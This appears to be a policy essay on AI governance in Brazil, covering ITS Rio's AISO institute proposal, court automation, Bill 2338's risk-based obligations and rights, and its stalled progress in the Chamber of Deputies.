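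From July 2022, ITS Rio worked with Rio's public defenders, who represent people too poor to pay a lawyer, in a project on patients' lawsuits over medicines. According to ITS Rio's *AI Development Model for the Brazilian Justice Ecosystem*, Brazil has one public defender for every 150,000 people and at least 500,000 pending cases about refused medicines. In the favelas where the project took place, 81% of the people the defenders helped earned no more than one minimum wage. The page does not credit Bottino or any other staff member.

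A committee that included health researchers and PretaLab, a non-governmental organisation, chose the questions before anyone built the tool. The team then analysed 13,812 database entries and found that over 97% of the organisations sued were public bodies, more than half of them municipal. This could help defenders decide which authorities to negotiate with, without subjecting any patient to an automated decision. The published results cover who gets sued but do not show that anyone received medicine sooner.

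Digital courts can also exclude people, even as they save time. Lemos praised the courts' electronic filing system, which spares users a trip to the courthouse, but complained that it required a digital certificate costing R$250 a year. In *IA e as mudanças no judiciário brasileiro*, a commentary for the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, Rodrigues, Mendonça and Nóvoa (2025) likewise ask how courts can pursue efficiency while remaining transparent and accountable.

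The risk that speed poses to due process depends on the task a court automates. If Hércules sorts a request into the wrong pile, a clerk can usually move it, and staff could use the time the tool saves on difficult cases. The argument for faster courts is strong here, but it is weaker for a tool that recommends how to decide an appeal. If a hurried judge accepts a wrong recommendation, a person may lose her case. If she then appeals, her appeal also adds to the courts' backlog.

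A court could test whether judges really check these recommendations. In a trial run, it could give judges old appeals that the tool is known to have matched with the wrong precedent and count how many of the errors they catch.

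## Safeguards and oversight for AI in Brazil

A court can run such a trial on its own initiative, but Brazil has no general AI law requiring other public bodies or companies to test their systems. Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate approved in December 2024, would create such duties. AISO, the institute that ITS Rio and CEBRI proposed, would only give advice.

Bottino's known statements support the institute. In a 2025 message to colleagues in other countries, signed "Celina and ITS team", she outlined the AISO proposal. Several sectors would govern the institute so that no single group could capture it. It would offer technical advice without regulating, give economic opportunity as much attention as safety, and cooperate with similar institutes abroad. She called this a chance to move beyond "risk-centric frameworks" towards "inclusivity, innovation, and local context". As in her 2017 texts,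 she wrote about inclusion rather than rights. She did not mention Bill 2338 or ask for human review, bans or fines, and no other statement by her on safeguards is known.

### Why pair safety with opportunities?

ITS Rio prepared the AISO report with CEBRI's support. The report names no individual authors, so Bottino's part in writing it is unknown. Microsoft partly funded the report and is a member of CEBRI, as are Google, Amazon Web Services and Huawei.

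The proposal responds to the AI safety institutes that governments began to set up in November 2023, starting with Britain and the United States. Most test advanced AI models and write guidance but cannot regulate. ITS Rio repeats a common criticism that the institutes' narrow focus on safety, and sometimes on threats to humanity's existence, drew attention away from fairness, bias and competitiveness. It adds that governments have many tools for finding risks, such as benchmarks and stress tests, but few for encouraging useful innovation beyond grants and lighter rules. It worries that vague talk of safety lets governments turn AI into a national security matter and close down public debate about development.

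These are better arguments for a broad view of safety than for promoting AI. An institute could study bias in benefit software without having to encourage cities to buy it. ITS Rio also points to the Paris summit of February 2025, where governments talked more about investment and less about risk, but a change in what governments want is not evidence that the risks are smaller. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on misuse, such as cyberattacks, rather than on opportunities. One suggestion from ITS Rio's own consultation was that AISO should work on safety alone and concentrate on "red lines", uses of AI that nobody should allow, such as mass surveillance.

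### How the institute would work

ITS Rio doesn't want the government or companies to have sole control of AISO, because whoever runs an institute alone can quickly reshape it. When ITS Rio wrote the report, the United States was reviewing its own institute after the repeal of President Joe Biden's order on AI risks.

The report outlines two possible designs. Experts from several sectors could run an independent centre. No single group could easily take it over, but officials would find it hard to join formally. Alternatively, the government could run the institute in close collaboration with outsiders, but raising money from outside the state would then be difficult. One of ITS Rio's models is CGI.br, the committee through which several sectors steer internet policy in Brazil. ITS Rio concedes that such bodies tend to be slower and more cautious.

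Members of the governing body would each represent a sector and need expertise in AI. This requirement should improve the technical advice, but it could exclude people whom AI systems affect. A community leader may know which families a system fails but be unable to explain the software. The consultation on the proposal had a similar weakness. In March 2025 ITS Rio discussed it with more than 25 Brazilian participants, two thirds of them from government and the rest from the private sector and academia. Yet CEBRI's *Artificial Intelligence Safety & Opportunities Institute (AISO) in Brazil*, a notice of a closed-door workshop that may have been the same meeting, listed civil society among the intended participants.

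AISO would have three functions: research, targeted practices and cooperation. Suppose several cities buy software that scores how badly families need help with their rent. AISO's researchers could check whether the scores match what social workers find on home visits. They could then turn that check into a protocol for any city to use, which is an example of what ITS Rio means by targeted practices. They could also cooperate by bringing cities, suppliers and foreign institutes together to compare results.

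The institute would adapt existing methods wherever possible, because specialists are scarce and new methods are expensive to develop. For example, it could rework a foreign bias test for Brazilian racial categories and public records.

AISO could not fine a company, stop a system, compensate a victim or make a city hand over its software. ITS Rio chose this limit so that AISO would complement the regulators rather than duplicate them. Companies may also be more willing to share information with an institute that cannot punish them. But AISO's advice would protect people only if someone with power acted on it.

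There is no known evidence that anyone has set up AISO. ITS Rio called the proposal exploratory, gave no budget, and left open whether funding should be public, private or both. The report lists annual funding of more than £50 million for Britain's institute and S$10 million for Singapore's. Other bodies may do some of the work proposed for AISO. Inmetro, the federal institute for measurement and technical standards, has opened an AI centre, and the federal government's AI plan includes a national centre for algorithmic transparency.

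### What Bill 2338 would require

Bill 2338 would classify AI systems by their effects on people's lives and fundamental rights, Brasil de Fato (2024) reported when the Senate approved it. *Brazilian Civil Society's Long Fight for Human Rights in AI Governance*, a case study by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, describes three classes. The law would ban systems that pose an excessive risk, regulate high-risk systems heavily and set basic requirements for the rest. In an article on the Senate vote, Vilela counts four levels, with separate medium and low ones. His examples of banned systems are weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and software that predicts crime.

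The developer or user of a high-risk system would have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of the harm the system could do and how to prevent it, before anyone used it. People would have to supervise the system in operation, and public bodies would face stricter rules than companies. Anyone significantly affected by a decision could demand an explanation and contest the result. The Senate's text also provides for human review, depending on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. This right would restore some of what Bolsonaro's veto kept out of the LGPD.

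The bill would also create a National System for Regulation and Governance of AI (SIA). Its "competent authority" would set standards, audit systems and punish violations, powers AISO would lack.

Before the Senate voted, pressure from technology companies led senators to leave the algorithms that recommend online content off the high-risk list, according to CIVICUS. Senators also removed most references to freedom of expression and "information integrity" after large technology companies and opposition members equated them with censorship.

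### A city ranks its welfare claims

Suppose a city can afford to help 1,000 families with their rent and receives 5,000 applications. Software ranks the families by need, and an official pays them in that order until the money runs out. The software treats unpaid electricity bills as a sign of hardship. A mother of three has no unpaid bills because she has no meter and pays a neighbour for power, so the software ranks her 1,340th and she gets no help.

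Under Bill 2338 this software would almost certainly be high-risk, so the city or its supplier would have to assess it in advance. If they visited a sample of applicants at home, they would probably notice that families without a meter ranked too low. But the supplier wants to sell the system and the city wants to use it, so their assessment would be much more reliable if the competent authority read it critically. AISO could offer the city a good test, but the city would be free to ignore it.

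After the ranking, the mother could use the bill to demand an explanation and contest her place. These rights would help her only if, unlike Article 20 of the LGPD, they also cover a ranking that an official then approves. AISO's design includes no procedure for individual complaints, though its researchers could treat hers as a sign that the software was faulty.

A remedy is difficult because the money is limited. If the city moves the mother up to 900th place, the family in 1,000th place loses its help. Other families without a meter, who never complained, would still rank too low. The city should therefore correct the software, rank everyone again, and find extra money for families it wrongly passed over.

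The competent authority could audit the system and impose a sanction, which would put pressure on the city to do all this. But a sanction would not pay the mother's rent. She would need a review by the city or a court order, and she can already go to court today. The bill would make her case easier to prove, because she could rely on an explanation of her ranking and perhaps an impact assessment. A ruling on one family's claim might never reach other cities that use the same software. AISO could not issue orders, but it could warn those cities.

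### Two years in the Chamber

None of the bill's protections is in force. The Chamber of Deputies received the text in March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the bill's official record. Between May and September, a special committee held 12 public hearings, which Data Privacy Brasil (2025) summarised. The federal government has since proposed a companion bill to create the SIA.

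In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the deputy responsible for the bill, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report. Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate first, because any changes the Chamber makes will go back there. By July Congress had put the vote off until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

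The latest account, Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026), reported on 19 November that the bill was still waiting for a vote in the Chamber and that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government had made it a priority for the end of the year. No later vote has surfaced, so as of early December 2026 the Chamber does not appear to have adopted any change to the Senate's text.

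Congress has attached 37 other proposals to the AI bill that deputies are considering, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) explains that the bill would also make AI developers pay copyright holders. The bill's protections for welfare claimants therefore depend partly on a commercial question that has little to do with those claimants.

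Narrower bills might bring some of the same protections. In June 2026 a congressional committee approved a consumer bill that includes a right to human review of automated decisions and audits for algorithmic discrimination (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026). Bill 846/2026, which covers how public bodies govern their use of AI, is closer to the mother's situation.

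### Enforceable duties and their cost

Rights groups want enforceable duties, partly because Congress nearly chose a much weaker law. An earlier proposal, Bill 21/2020, had few rules on risk or oversight. Yasmin Curzi, a law professor at FGV, told CIVICUS that it would have left "only the industry regulating itself". Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of 51 academic and civil society organisations, pressed the Senate for a stronger text and has campaigned to ban facial recognition in public spaces. In its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023), the coalition argued that without regulation AI would perpetuate existing discrimination in Brazilian society, and it wanted transparency and diversity from the design stage onwards.

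Not all business groups oppose an AI law. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, complained that the lack of one creates legal uncertainty and called for clear rules that encourage innovation without compromising safety or fundamental rights. Others object to the current bill. An article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) warned that the bill, which is meant to make the rules predictable, could make them less so if the Chamber left it unchanged.

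Assessments could be a considerable burden for small Brazilian developers, because part of the cost is the same whatever the size of the contract. An assessment that costs R$100,000 would take up a tenth of a R$1 million contract, but only a thousandth of a R$100 million one. Some small firms might leave public contracts to large foreign competitors. The risk classes limit this problem, since a start-up that sells stock-control software to shops would probably face only the basic requirements. The price of software that determines which families get help with their rent should include the cost of finding out whether it works.

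AISO could reduce that cost by publishing a tested protocol, so that small firms would not each have to develop their own. The institute would therefore be useful alongside the bill, though it would be a poor replacement for it.

Companies have better access than civil society groups to the people who will decide. Curzi pointed out that most of these groups are based outside Brasília and find lawyers and regular lobbying expensive, while companies can afford to meet legislators and regulators all the time.

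There is no known ITS Rio statement for or against Bill 2338 as a whole. The AISO report describes the bill's oversight system and recommends that the institute stay separate from the SIA but work with it, to help "bridge the gap between regulation and opportunity". ITS Rio's *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* (2025), a summary of the proposal, likewise says the institute would not overlap with existing regulators. Both positions are consistent with either supporting the Senate's text or preferring a lighter one.
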